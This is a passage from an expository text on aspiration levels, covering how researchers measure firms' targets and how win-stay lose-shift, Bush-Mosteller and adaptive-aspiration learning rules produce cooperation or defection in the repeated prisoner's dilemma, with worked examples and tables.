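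The radio stations in Greve's study roughly follow win-stay lose-shift, the rule of repeating an action after a satisfactory payoff and switching after an unsatisfactory one. In any given month, however, most stations below their aspiration level keep their format, and some above it change. A game-theory model would describe the stations better with a switching probability that depends on the size of the shortfall than with an automatic switch.

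### How researchers calculate a firm's aspiration level

Researchers rarely know what managers were aiming for, so they calculate an aspiration level. A *historical* aspiration level comes from the firm's own past results. Researchers update it like the adaptive price limit in the last section, with weight b on the old level and 1 − b on the latest result. A *social* aspiration level is usually the average result of similar firms. Game theorists have also modelled firms that aspire to the average profit.

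Suppose a radio station had a historical aspiration level of 5% of the audience and then got 6%. With b = 0.5, its new level is 5.5%. This year it gets 6% again, while similar stations average 7%. The table shows its performance under four definitions.

| Aspiration level based on | Level | The station's 6% share is |
|---|---|---|
| Its own past | 5.5% | satisfactory |
| Similar stations | 7% | not satisfactory |
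| An equal mix of the two | 6.25% | not satisfactory |
| Similar stations if it is behind them, otherwise its own past | 7% | not satisfactory |

If the station keeps its format, this looks like satisficing under the first definition and a failure to respond under the other three. Researchers must also choose the value of b, the group of similar firms and the measure of performance. If they try several values of b and keep the one that best predicts when firms change, they have partly chosen the threshold to fit the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

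Bromiley and Harris (2014), in *A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations*, tested three ways of combining past and peer performance, each with six performance measures, to predict research spending, financial misrepresentation and income uncertainty. The results moderately favoured keeping historical and social aspirations separate over switching between them, so firms may have more than one threshold. *All Aspirations are Not Created Equal*, a study of American commercial banks from 1988 to 2005, also found that historical and social comparisons had different effects on how banks acquired other banks.

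Reviews of this research have found no single typical response. In *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, Verver, van Zelst and colleagues combined 259 estimates from 154 studies. The estimates varied widely, although most of this literature predicts that firms respond more when they are below their aspiration level. *Self-assessment versus self-improvement motives*, a meta-analysis of 99 studies, traces some of the variation to the choice of peers. Results differ depending on whether a firm is compared with similar firms or with the best performers, especially when the firm is above its aspiration level.

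Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between firms. A firm that has fallen short may look for new products if it has money to spend and cut back if it is close to bankruptcy. But researchers calculate aspiration levels in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the firms and how much from the calculation.

### High stakes and unobserved thresholds

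Laboratory participants usually make unfamiliar choices for small amounts of money. Pope and Schweitzer note that many economists expected experience, competition and high stakes to eliminate the kinds of mistakes found in laboratories. Their golfers had all three and still putted better for par than for birdie. Farber's taxi drivers, however, responded more to good fares as they gained experience. This may be because a driver can easily notice how much a slow evening pays, while a golfer is unlikely to notice a difference of two putts in a hundred.

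But in most of these studies, the researchers did not ask people what they counted as a loss or as good enough. Crawford and Meng calculated their drivers' targets from earlier shifts, and Pope and Schweitzer assumed that par was the reference point. If such a threshold fails to predict someone's behaviour, that person may have a different threshold or none.

In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson avoided some of this uncertainty by asking 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya how much cash they needed each day. Many of the drivers treated that amount as the day's income target. Dupas and Robinson suggest that the drivers use this personal rule to keep from quitting too early, because the work is exhausting. The target works much like an aspiration level, because a driver who has earned enough for the day can stop. In a repeated game, however, a player who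 has earned enough keeps doing the same thing.

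## Learning with a fixed aspiration in repeated two-player games

### Win-stay lose-shift

Greve's radio stations roughly followed win-stay lose-shift, a rule that game theorists also call Pavlov. In the running example of the prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a player using this rule with an aspiration of A = 2 repeats an action after getting 3 or 4 and switches after getting 0 or 1. The player does not need to know the payoff matrix, or even that there is another player.

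Suppose two such players are cooperating and player 1 defects by mistake.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 and 3 | both stay |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 4 and 0 | player 1 stays, player 2 switches |
| 3 | defects | defects | 1 and 1 | both switch |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 and 3 | both stay |

Player 1 gets 5 points over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6, so even the player who made the mistake is worse off. Player 2 gets 1 instead of 6.

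The best-known strategy for this game is *tit-for-tat*, which copies the other player's last action. It won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. But when one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other until another accident interrupts them, and in the long run they average only 2 points a round.

In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund simulated mutation and selection in populations of strategies that cooperate with some probability. Win-stay lose-shift did unexpectedly well, which Nowak and Sigmund attributed to its ability to correct mistakes and exploit players who always cooperate. If a win-stay lose-shift player defects by accident against someone who always cooperates, the payoff is 4, which is satisfactory, so the player keeps defecting.

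The second advantage of win-stay lose-shift over tit-for-tat is that it exploits unconditional cooperators, which is unattractive but protects cooperation. When nobody makes mistakes, unconditional cooperators do as well in a tit-for-tat population as tit-for-tat players do, so they can become common by chance. Permanent defectors can then spread by exploiting them. In a population of win-stay lose-shift players, unconditional cooperators earn less than everyone else and stay rare.

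### Competition with permanent defectors

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, worked out when win-stay lose-shift wins this kind of competition. They calculated how four strategies do against one another in a very long game with rare mistakes. With the running payoffs, the row player's average per round is as follows.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay lose-shift |
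|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

In their model, one member of the population reproduces at each step, and members with higher payoffs are more likely to be the one. The offspring replaces a randomly chosen member and very occasionally has a different strategy. In a large population, win-stay lose-shift takes over if

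R > (T + P)/2 and P < (T + R + P + S)/4.

The first condition compares the payoffs of a win-stay lose-shift player and a permanent defector when each faces a win-stay lose-shift partner. Against the defector, the partner is never satisfied and switches every round, so the defector alternates between 4 and 1 and averages 2.5. That is less than the 3 that two win-stay lose-shift players each earn against one another, so a lone defector cannot spread. If T were above 5, the defector would average more than 3 and permanent defection would take over.

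The second condition, 1 < 2 in the running game, compares two defectors with two tit-for-tat players. Tit-for-tat loses almost nothing against defectors and earns more against itself than defectors earn against each other, so it can spread through a population of defectors. Win-stay lose-shift earns as much against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does and more against itself, so it can spread in turn. Imhof and colleagues describe tit-for-tat as a catalyst for cooperation because it makes the change from defection to cooperation possible but does not remain common.

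Without tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift has to displace defectors directly, which is harder because it earns only 0.5 against them. In a population split evenly between win-stay lose-shift and permanent defection, the first averages (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75 and the second averages (2.5 + 1)/2 = 1.75. The two strategies therefore tie in the running game, and win-stay lose-shift needs slightly better payoffs to win.

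Imhof and colleagues also express the boundary as a ratio, b/c, where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the running game puts it in this form, with b = 3 and c = 1. Without tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift needs b/c to be above 3, or somewhat higher if payoffs strongly affect reproduction. With tit-for-tat, the ratio only has to be above 2. In a calculation for a population of 10,000 with all four strategies and c = 1, win-stay lose-shift's share was about 6% at b = 2, 97% at b = 2.5 and virtually 100% at b = 3.

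Adding a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which cooperates after one defection in ten, changed the result only when cooperation was less profitable. At b = 2 the forgiving strategy had about two-thirds of the population, but at b = 3 win-stay lose-shift still had virtually all of it. The order of moves matters more, because win-stay lose-shift no longer corrects mistakes if the players act in turn instead of simultaneously.

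Imhof and colleagues assume an aspiration level between P and R, which excludes players with A = 0.5 or A = 3.5. Win-stay lose-shift would work badly for such players. With A = 0.5, a player cooperates until someone defects on them and then defects for good, because defecting always pays at least 1. Two players with A = 3.5 who start by cooperating find 3 unsatisfactory and switch to defecting, then find 1 unsatisfactory and switch back. The model's results are therefore evidence for win-stay lose-shift with a suitable aspiration level, but they do not show how a player would come to have one.

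### A gradual version of the rule

Under win-stay lose-shift, a player changes action after one bad payoff, and a payoff of 1 has the same effect as a payoff of 0. In 1955, Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published a more gradual rule, in which a player takes each action with some probability and adjusts these probabilities a little after every payoff. Rules like this, in which a player learns from their own payoffs, are called *aspiration learning*.

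The first step converts the payoff into a *stimulus*, s, between −1 and +1:

s = (payoff − A) / (largest distance between A and any of the four payoffs).

With A = 2, the largest distance between a payoff and A is 2, so the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 have stimuli of +1, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.

The second step changes the probability q of the action the player has just taken. The learning rate l, between 0 and 1, determines how large the change is:

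new q = q + (1 − q) × l × s if s is positive or zero,

new q = q + q × l × s if s is negative.

A satisfactory payoff moves q part of the way toward 1, and an unsatisfactory one moves it part of the way toward 0. The other action has probability 1 − q. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* applies the same kind of update to players who each interact with several neighbours.

Suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.5. If both players cooperate, the stimulus is +0.5 and that player's probability of cooperating rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. The table shows all four outcomes.

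| Player | Other player | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | +0.5 | 0.625 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| defects | cooperates | 4 | +1 | 0.25 |
| defects | defects | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both make this player more likely to cooperate. When one player cooperates and the other defects, both become less likely to cooperate, because the cooperator's payoff is below its aspiration and the defector's is above.

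Win-stay lose-shift is the extreme case, in which any satisfactory payoff moves q to 1 and any unsatisfactory one moves it to 0. The gradual rule may help explain how people behave in games, since *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) uses reinforcement learning to account for how people cooperate in group experiments.

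### Two kinds of resting point

In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache simulated pairs of Bush-Mosteller players in the prisoner's dilemma and other social dilemmas. They found two kinds of state that attract the players.

In a *self-reinforcing equilibrium*, each player chooses one action with probability 1 and gets more than their aspiration level, so neither changes. With A = 2, the only such equilibrium in the running game is the one where both players always cooperate.

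In a *self-correcting equilibrium*, satisfactory and unsatisfactory payoffs both occur, but their effects cancel out on average. If the players cooperate a little more or less than they do at the equilibrium, they tend to drift back to it.

A short calculation gives its position in the running game. Suppose both players cooperate with probability p. They take the same action with probability p² + (1 − p)², which raises p by (1 − p)l/2. They take different actions with probability 2p(1 − p), which lowers p by pl. The expected change is therefore

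[p² + (1 − p)²] × (1 − p)l/2 − 2p(1 − p) × pl = l(1 − p)(½ − p − p²).

The expected change is zero at p = 1, where cooperation is certain, and at p = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37. It is positive below 0.37 and negative between 0.37 and 1, so on average the players move toward cooperating about 37% of the time, unless they are already certain to cooperate.

When p is high, the players can escape because p usually rises, even though it falls on average. Suppose both players have reached p = 0.9, with l = 0.5. They take the same action 82% of the time, almost always by cooperating, and p rises to 0.925. The other 18% of the time, one of them defects and p falls to 0.45. The expected value of p after the round is about 0.84.

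Each round of mutual cooperation also makes the next one more likely. With l = 0.5, it moves p a quarter of the way to 1, so the probability that a player defects falls from 10% to 7.5%, then 5.6%, then 4.2%. This probability shrinks so fast that the players may never defect again. Izquierdo and colleagues calculated that two players who start at p = 0.9 have about a 44% chance of cooperating forever. If they don't, p falls, but they can start another run of mutual cooperation later.

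Macy and Flache called this chance escape from the self-correcting equilibrium *stochastic collusion*. The players only need to match each other's actions by chance for long enough. They do not plan it or punish each other for defecting.

### Replicating the model

Izquierdo and colleagues replicated Macy and Flache's model because they were puzzled that every pair in some experiments locked into mutual cooperation. Under the Bush-Mosteller rule, a probability that starts between 0 and 1 never reaches 0 or 1, so a pair that cooperates with probability 0.999999 could still defect. If any simulated pair reached exactly 1, the simulation must have departed from the rule, perhaps because the computer rounded the number.

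The lock-in is nevertheless real. Izquierdo and colleagues had already proved that almost all such pairs with fixed aspirations converge to a self-reinforcing equilibrium if one exists. In the running game with A = 2, both players' probabilities of cooperating therefore approach 1 with probability 1, from any starting values strictly between 0 and 1.

Macy and Flache required only that the expected change be zero at a self-correcting equilibrium. Izquierdo and colleagues found a point in a stag hunt that meets this requirement, with both players cooperating half the time, but small departures from it grow instead of shrinking. They therefore also had to tighten the definition to exclude such unstable points.

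How long players take to reach lasting cooperation depends heavily on the learning rate, l. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs at each of two rates, with each player starting at a 0.5 probability of cooperating. With l = 0.5, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With l = 1/16, the probabilities were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

Slow learners need a much longer run of luck. To get from 0.37 to above 0.9 without a setback, a pair with l = 0.5 must take matching actions seven times in a row, which happens about 4% of the time. A pair with l = 1/16 must do so 59 times in a row, which has a probability of less than one in a billion. Slow learners can also escape with some setbacks along the way, but this is extremely rare in the simulations too.

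The theorem about eventual cooperation therefore has little practical meaning for slow learners. Anyone who watched them for a million rounds would conclude that they cooperate a bit more than a third of the time. Experiments with human players are usually far shorter, so the self-correcting equilibrium may predict slow learners' behavior better than eventual cooperation does.

### Aspirations that are too low or too high

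Macy and Flache found that lasting cooperation also requires an aspiration level in the right range. With A = 0.5, the mutual defection payoff of 1 is satisfactory, so mutual defection is a second self-reinforcing equilibrium. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated pairs of players with this aspiration level, a learning rate of 0.5 and an initial 90% probability of cooperating. About 70% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation and 30% in mutual defection.

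With an aspiration level of A = 3.5, no outcome satisfies both players, so there is no self-reinforcing equilibrium. Even mutual cooperation makes them slightly less likely to cooperate again. Repeating the calculation above gives a self-correcting equilibrium at a cooperation probability of about 0.43, where the players cooperate fairly often but never settle on one outcome.

Within the range of aspirations where only mutual cooperation satisfies both players, the exact level also matters under the Bush-Mosteller rule, though not under win-stay lose-shift. A payoff of 3 reinforces the action that earned it much more when the aspiration is 1.5 than when it is 2.9. The table shows how this affects two players who start at p = 0.9 with l = 0.5.

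| Aspiration level | Stimulus from mutual cooperation | Chance of cooperating in every round forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +0.6 | 50% |
| 2 | +0.5 | 44% |
| 2.5 | +0.2 | 13% |
| 2.9 | +0.03 | about 7 in a million |

Players with an aspiration level of 2.9 are therefore much more likely to relapse than players with a level of 1.5, although both regard the same outcomes as satisfactory.

### The effect of small mistakes

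The Bush-Mosteller players described so far always carry out the action they choose. Izquierdo and colleagues also simulated players with "trembling hands", who occasionally take the other action by accident. Even very rare accidents can change the long-run outcome, because they prevent any chain of mutual cooperation from lasting forever.

With A = 2 and l = 0.5, a single accidental defection halves both players' probability of cooperating. At an accident rate of one in a thousand, these pairs spent much of their time close to full cooperation, cooperated less after an accident, and recovered fairly quickly. Pairs with l = 0.25 stayed near a cooperation probability of 0.37 for much longer before they recovered. More frequent accidents reduced cooperation further because they both disrupted it and interrupted the recovery.

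With A = 0.5, accidents remove lasting cooperation almost completely. If two players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the defector gets 4 and becomes much more likely to defect again, while the other gets 0 and becomes somewhat less likely to cooperate. The pair can then end up in mutual defection. If both are defecting and one cooperates by accident, the cooperator gets 0 and learns not to do it again, while the other gets 4 and becomes even more likely to defect. To leave mutual defection, both must cooperate at the same time.

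One accident can therefore end mutual cooperation, but ending mutual defection takes two at the same time. When accidents are rare, two at once are much rarer, so the players spend nearly all their time defecting in the long run. Game theorists call an outcome *stochastically stable* if players still spend a non-negligible share of their time there as the accident rate approaches zero. The simulations suggest that mutual defection is the only such outcome with A = 0.5, even though most pairs that start at 90% end up cooperating when there are no accidents.

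### Aspirations that match what players earn

Two players with A = 2 who settle into mutual cooperation each earn 3 points per round, and it would be odd if they went on hoping for only 2. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, therefore required each player's aspiration level to equal the long-run average payoff the player earns by learning with that level. They call such a state an *equilibrium with consistent aspirations*. Because the aspiration level stays fixed during the game, they do not model how players arrive at it. Models in which aspirations change with experience cover that process.

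Their results hold for any learning rule that meets three conditions. The rule must make an action more likely after a satisfactory payoff, give every other action some chance of being played after an unsatisfactory one, and keep players from giving up a favoured action too abruptly. The Bush-Mosteller rule meets these conditions, but win-stay lose-shift does not, because its players drop an action completely after one unsatisfactory payoff.

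Consistency alone would rule out very few outcomes. Two players who aspire to 1 and always defect earn exactly 1, so they have no reason to try anything else. The same is true of any pair of actions the players always repeat, if each aspires to exactly the payoff they receive. Bendor and colleagues therefore added trembles. With a small probability, a player forgets what they have learned and restarts with a random probability for each action. A tremble could also represent an experiment, or a newcomer replacing the player.

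They proved that, for any positive tremble probability, the players' long-run behaviour does not depend on their starting point. The aspiration level must then match the average payoff from that behaviour, and the equilibrium is the limit as the tremble probability approaches zero. In a slightly weaker version, which they call nearly consistent, the match only has to hold in the limit.

The table applies this requirement to the running game when both players have the same aspiration level.

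| Aspiration level | Long-run outcome with very rare trembles | Average payoff | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | mutual defection | 1 | no |
| 1 | mutual defection | 1 | yes |
| 2 | mutual cooperation | 3 | no |
| 3 | mutual cooperation | 3 | yes |
| 3.5 | no settled outcome | at most 3 | no |

Only aspiration levels of 1 and 3 equal the payoffs they lead to. Any level between them leads to mutual cooperation, which pays more than the players aspire to. The level A = 2 in Macy and Flache's simulations is therefore useful for studying how cooperation starts, but it would not last among players who adjust their aspirations to the payoffs they receive.

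Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the stricter sense, and mutual defection is one in at least the weaker sense. Players who have come to expect a payoff of 1 can therefore stay at 1. They can leave mutual defection only if both tremble together, while a single tremble can end mutual cooperation, which is also why mistakes favour defection when A = 0.5. Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on their initial expectations.

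Two players can also have different aspirations. Bendor and colleagues could not rule out a long-run outcome in which one player defects more often and averages above 3 while the other averages between 1 and 3. Neither player can average less than 1 in the long run, because always defecting guarantees at least 1.

Even so, the requirement rules out most of the possibilities. The folk theorem, a standard result in the theory of repeated games, shows that patient players who can plan and threaten punishments can sustain a wide range of average payoffs in equilibrium, including 1.5 each or 2.2 each. Players who learn from a consistent aspiration level cannot stay at such in-between payoffs, because both would find mutual cooperation more than satisfactory and would sooner or later settle on it.

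In some games, only the better outcome lasts. Suppose two players get 3 each if both choose left, 1 each if both choose right, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are choosing right and expect 1, and one tries left by chance, the other gets 0, is dissatisfied, and may try left too. A single tremble can therefore move both players to the better outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, when both players are defecting and one cooperates by chance, the other gets 4, which encourages them to keep defecting.

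Bendor and colleagues' result describes the limit but doesn't give the time needed to reach it. An aspiration level that matches steady cooperation must be very close to 3, and at that level a payoff of 3 provides almost no reinforcement. The 7-in-a-million figure for A = 2.9 suggests that Bush-Mosteller players with consistent aspirations could take a very long time to recover from a tremble. Trembles would have to be rarer still for the average payoff to stay near 3.

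### Why defection does not pay for long

Mutual cooperation can persist here because both players are learning at the same time, even though it is not a Nash equilibrium of the game played once.

Suppose both players aspire to slightly less than 3 and player 1 experiments with defecting. Player 1 gets 4 and wants to defect again. Player 2 gets 0 and becomes more inclined to defect. Soon both defect and get 1, which satisfies neither, so both become more inclined to cooperate. The win-stay lose-shift players at the start of this section went through the same cycle in three rounds.

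Player 2 tries something else only because it had a bad result, and it may not know that player 1 exists. To an observer, though, player 2 seems to punish player 1 and then forgive. Bendor and colleagues compare the pattern to a *trigger strategy*, in which a player deliberately answers a defection by withdrawing cooperation.

Bendor and colleagues also checked whether a poor learning rule could explain the departure from Nash equilibrium. In a one-person version with no randomness in the payoffs, consistent aspirations always lead to the best option. Trembles make the learner eventually try every option, and once used to the best one, the learner finds the others disappointing. The same rule produces mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because each player's payoffs depend on how the other reacts.

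### Meeting the same partner

This feedback requires the same two players to keep meeting. A permanent defector who always faces the same win-stay lose-shift partner averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the defector instead meets a new partner every round in a large population of cooperators, it gets 4 each time. Its partners become dissatisfied, but the defector has moved on by the time they react. Bendor and colleagues argue that defection keeps its advantage and spreads in such a population.

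The partners' reactions also harm people who had nothing to do with the original defection. Suppose everyone in a large population plays win-stay lose-shift with A = 2 and meets a random partner each round. If a fraction x cooperates in one round, a fraction x² + (1 − x)² cooperates in the next, made up of those who cooperated with a cooperator and those who defected on a defector. Starting from 99%, cooperation falls to 98%, 96%, 93% and 86% in the next four rounds and eventually levels off at 50%, while the average payoff falls from about 3 to 2.

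The same rule repairs a mistake in two rounds when a player has a fixed partner. If partners are random, an exploited player defects against someone who was cooperating, and that partner then defects against someone else, so the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first.

Larger groups weaken the feedback even when the members stay the same. One player's defection has a smaller effect on everyone else's payoff, so the others have less reason to react. If cooperation breaks down, all the members have to return to it at about the same time, and Bendor and colleagues note that this becomes exponentially harder as the group grows. When there are so many players that no individual affects the others, only Nash equilibria can last.

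The feedback also depends on how much weight players give to their latest payoff. If player 2 judges an action by its average payoff over all 1,000 rounds played so far, one defection by player 1 hardly changes that average. Player 1 could then defect for many rounds before player 2 reacted, earning 4 in each.

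## Aspirations that change with experience or with the success of others

### Getting used to a payoff

Bendor and colleagues required aspirations to match what players earn, but did not model how players arrive at such aspirations. In most models that do, each player updates A after every round:

new A = (1 − h) × old A + h × latest payoff.

The weight h is between 0 and 1. If h = 0, the aspiration level never changes, and if h = 1, it always equals the latest payoff. (Researchers calculate a firm's historical aspiration level with the same formula, where h is 1 − b.)

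With this rule, a player who keeps getting a bad payoff gradually comes to accept it. The table shows the aspiration level of a player who starts at A = 2 and gets 1 from mutual defection in every round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with h = 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| A with h = 0.1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.81 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.59 |

Suppose two such players each switch with a probability equal to half their shortfall. That probability starts at 50%. With h = 0.5, it halves every round, and the chance that neither player ever switches is about 8%. With h = 0.1, that chance is about 8 in a million. Slow updating keeps the players dissatisfied for longer, which gives them more time to find something better.

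### The 1998 cooperation theorem

In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) proved that slow updating of aspirations can lead two players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma to cooperate. A player in their model repeats an action as long as its payoff meets the aspiration level. If the payoff falls short, the player switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall but stays below 1, so even a very disappointed player sometimes repeats the action. Game theorists call this inertia. Aspirations follow the updating formula except for occasional trembles, which move an aspiration to a random level around its current value.

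The theorem is that both players cooperate most of the time in the long run if updating is slow enough and trembles are rare enough.

Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, applied the same rule to bargaining and explained why it works. The argument carries over to the running game (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). Without trembles, the players eventually repeat the same actions forever, with aspirations equal to their payoffs. They may both cooperate and aspire to 3, or both defect and aspire to 1. One may also exploit the other, with aspirations of 4 and 0. If trembles are very rare, the players spend nearly all their time in one of these states, so the long-run outcome depends on which states a single tremble can end.

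A tremble can move the players out of mutual defection. The table shows a possible path with h = 0.1, after a tremble has raised player 1's aspiration from 1 to 1.5.

| Round | Aspirations | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 and 1.00 | defects | defects | 1 and 1 | player 1 switches |
| 2 | 1.45 and 1.00 | cooperates | defects | 0 and 4 | player 1 switches |
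| 3 | 1.31 and 1.30 | defects | defects | 1 and 1 | both switch |
| 4 | 1.27 and 1.27 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 and 3 | both stay |

Getting 4 in round 2 raises player 2's aspiration above 1, so player 2 is no longer satisfied with mutual defection. The players may not switch to cooperation together at the first opportunity, but they get many more chances if aspirations fall slowly. Once they both cooperate, both are satisfied and their aspirations rise toward 3.

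A tremble does less damage to mutual cooperation. If player 1's aspiration jumps to 3.2, player 1 may defect, player 2 reacts, and both soon get 1, far below their aspirations. With h = 0.01, even 200 rounds of mutual defection in a row would only lower an aspiration of 3 to about 1.27, and the players could return to cooperation in any of those rounds. Player 1's aspiration drops below 3 along the way, after which mutual cooperation satisfies both again. A downward tremble has no effect, because a player who aspires to 2.8 is still satisfied with 3.

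The state in which one player exploits the other is also fragile, because the exploited player stops accepting a payoff of 0 as soon as their aspiration rises slightly.

With aspirations fixed at 1, two players could leave mutual defection only if both trembled at the same time. Here one tremble is enough, because one player's tremble changes what the other regards as satisfactory.

The assumption of slow updating has some support. Bendor and colleagues cite psychological evidence that aspirations adapt to experience, but more slowly than actions do. However, the theorem does not specify how slow the updating must be or how long the players take to reach cooperation.

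### Players who adjust too fast

Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1999) were more pessimistic in *The efficiency of adapting aspiration levels*. They analysed win-stay lose-shift players with changing aspirations in all kinds of two-action games and concluded that rules based only on a player's own payoff often cannot produce efficient outcomes.

One of their rules sets h = 1, so players compare each payoff with the previous one. The next table shows what happens in the running game when two such players have been cooperating and player 1 defects by mistake.

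| Round | Aspirations | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 3 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 4 and 0 | player 2 switches |
| 2 | 4 and 0 | defects | defects | 1 and 1 | player 1 switches |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | cooperates | defects | 0 and 4 | player 1 switches |
| 4 | 0 and 4 | defects | defects | 1 and 1 | player 2 switches |
| 5 | 1 and 1 | defects | cooperates | 4 and 0 | player 2 switches |

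Round 6 is the same as round 2, so the cycle repeats, and both players average 1.5. With a fixed aspiration of 2, both would have gone back to cooperating after round 2. Here player 2 has just received 0 and is content with 1, so only player 1 goes back to cooperating.

Very slow updating avoids this problem. Posch and colleagues found that it leads to cooperation, but only if the temptation payoff T is not too large. To see why T matters, suppose player 1 aspires to slightly more than 3 and player 2 to 2, and both always switch after an unsatisfactory payoff. They repeat a cycle of three rounds in which both cooperate, then player 1 alone defects, then both defect. Player 1 averages (3 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2.67, so player 1's aspiration falls until 3 is good enough and the cycle ends. If T were 5.5, player 1 would average 3.17 and still find 3 unsatisfactory, player 2 would average 1.33, and the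 cycle would never end. Player 1's average is below R only if T + P is less than 2R, which is also the condition for win-stay lose-shift to resist permanent defectors.

Cho and Matsui (2005), in *Learning aspiration in repeated games*, reached a similar result for players who aspire to the average of all their past payoffs. These players cooperate in the limit if and only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is modest. After n rounds, the latest payoff has a weight of about 1/n in the average, so aspirations move less and less.

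| Model | Weight on latest payoff | After an unsatisfactory payoff | Lasting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posch and colleagues, fast updating | 1 | always switch | difficult |
| Posch and colleagues, slow updating | close to 0 | always switch | if T is not too large |
| Cho and Matsui | about 1/n | may switch | if T is not too large |
| Karandikar and colleagues | close to 0 | may switch; rare trembles | most of the time |

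Speed therefore explains much of the disagreement, and chance probably explains the rest. A player who sometimes repeats an unsatisfactory action eventually breaks any regular cycle, and the players in the 1998 model have plenty of time to do so between trembles. Cho and Matsui's players also switch at random, but after many rounds their aspirations hardly respond to a lucky run, so they may not be able to escape this way.

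### Strong reactions and moderate speeds

Updating does not have to be extremely slow if players react strongly to their payoffs. Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, modified the Bush-Mosteller rule by making the stimulus

s = tanh(β × (payoff − A)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and β measures how sensitive the player is. With β = 3 and A = 2.9, a payoff of 3 gives a stimulus of 0.29, compared with 0.03 under the original rule. This largely removes the weakness of players whose aspirations are close to what they earn.

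In simulations with T = 5 and the other payoffs as in the running game, pairs cooperated most of the time when β was above about 2.7 and h was small. With β = 3, values of h up to about 0.25 made little difference to how profitable cooperation had to be. Cooperation often appeared within 100 rounds, and it survived at a lower level when players carried out the wrong action 10% of the time. When h was below about 0.03, aspirations had not settled even after 1,000 rounds, and the result depended heavily on their starting values. In an experiment of ordinary length, people who updated their aspirations that slowly would look much like players with a fixed aspiration.

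A changing aspiration level also helps against other kinds of opponent. A win-stay lose-shift player with a fixed aspiration of A = 2 averages 0.5 against a player who always defects. Against the same opponent, Masuda and Nakamura's players lowered their aspirations to about 1, kept defecting, and earned about 1. Against a player who always cooperates, they earned more than 4.5 out of a maximum of 5. They did less well against tit-for-tat, averaging about 2.5 when steady cooperation would have earned 3. In one evolutionary simulation, 25 of these players took over a population that also contained 2,560 players with fixed rules based on the last round.

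Players with fixed aspirations may find it harder to establish cooperation. In the running game, two players with A = 3.5 alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging 2 each. A player with A = 2 who meets one of them averages only 1.33, so a few such players cannot spread through a population with A = 3.5. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) argues from a similar comparison that cooperation requires players to adjust their aspirations through experience.

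Changing aspirations can also disrupt coordination. *Ethnic markers and the emergence of group-specific norms* describes simulated groups that learn to coordinate using visible markers, such as style of dress. They succeed only when aspirations are in a middle range. When aspirations follow payoffs, many individuals' aspirations end up outside that range, those individuals behave randomly, and coordination breaks down.

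### Starting with high hopes

In games where the same outcome is best for everyone, players can reach it by starting with high aspirations. Pazgal (1998), in *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games*, proved that with certain kinds of tremble and high enough initial aspirations, players almost always end up there. Kim (1999) found the same when aspirations start close to the best payoff and adjust slowly.

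Suppose two players get 3 each if both choose left, 1 each if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. Both start with an aspiration of A = 3 and choose at random whenever they are dissatisfied. With h = 0.05, their aspirations take at least 22 rounds to fall below 1, and until then only the better outcome satisfies them. They have a one-in-four chance of both choosing left in each round, so the chance that they fail to do so in 22 rounds is about 0.2%. With h = 0.5, aspirations can drop below 1 after two rounds, and the chance that they fail to both choose left in either round is 56%.

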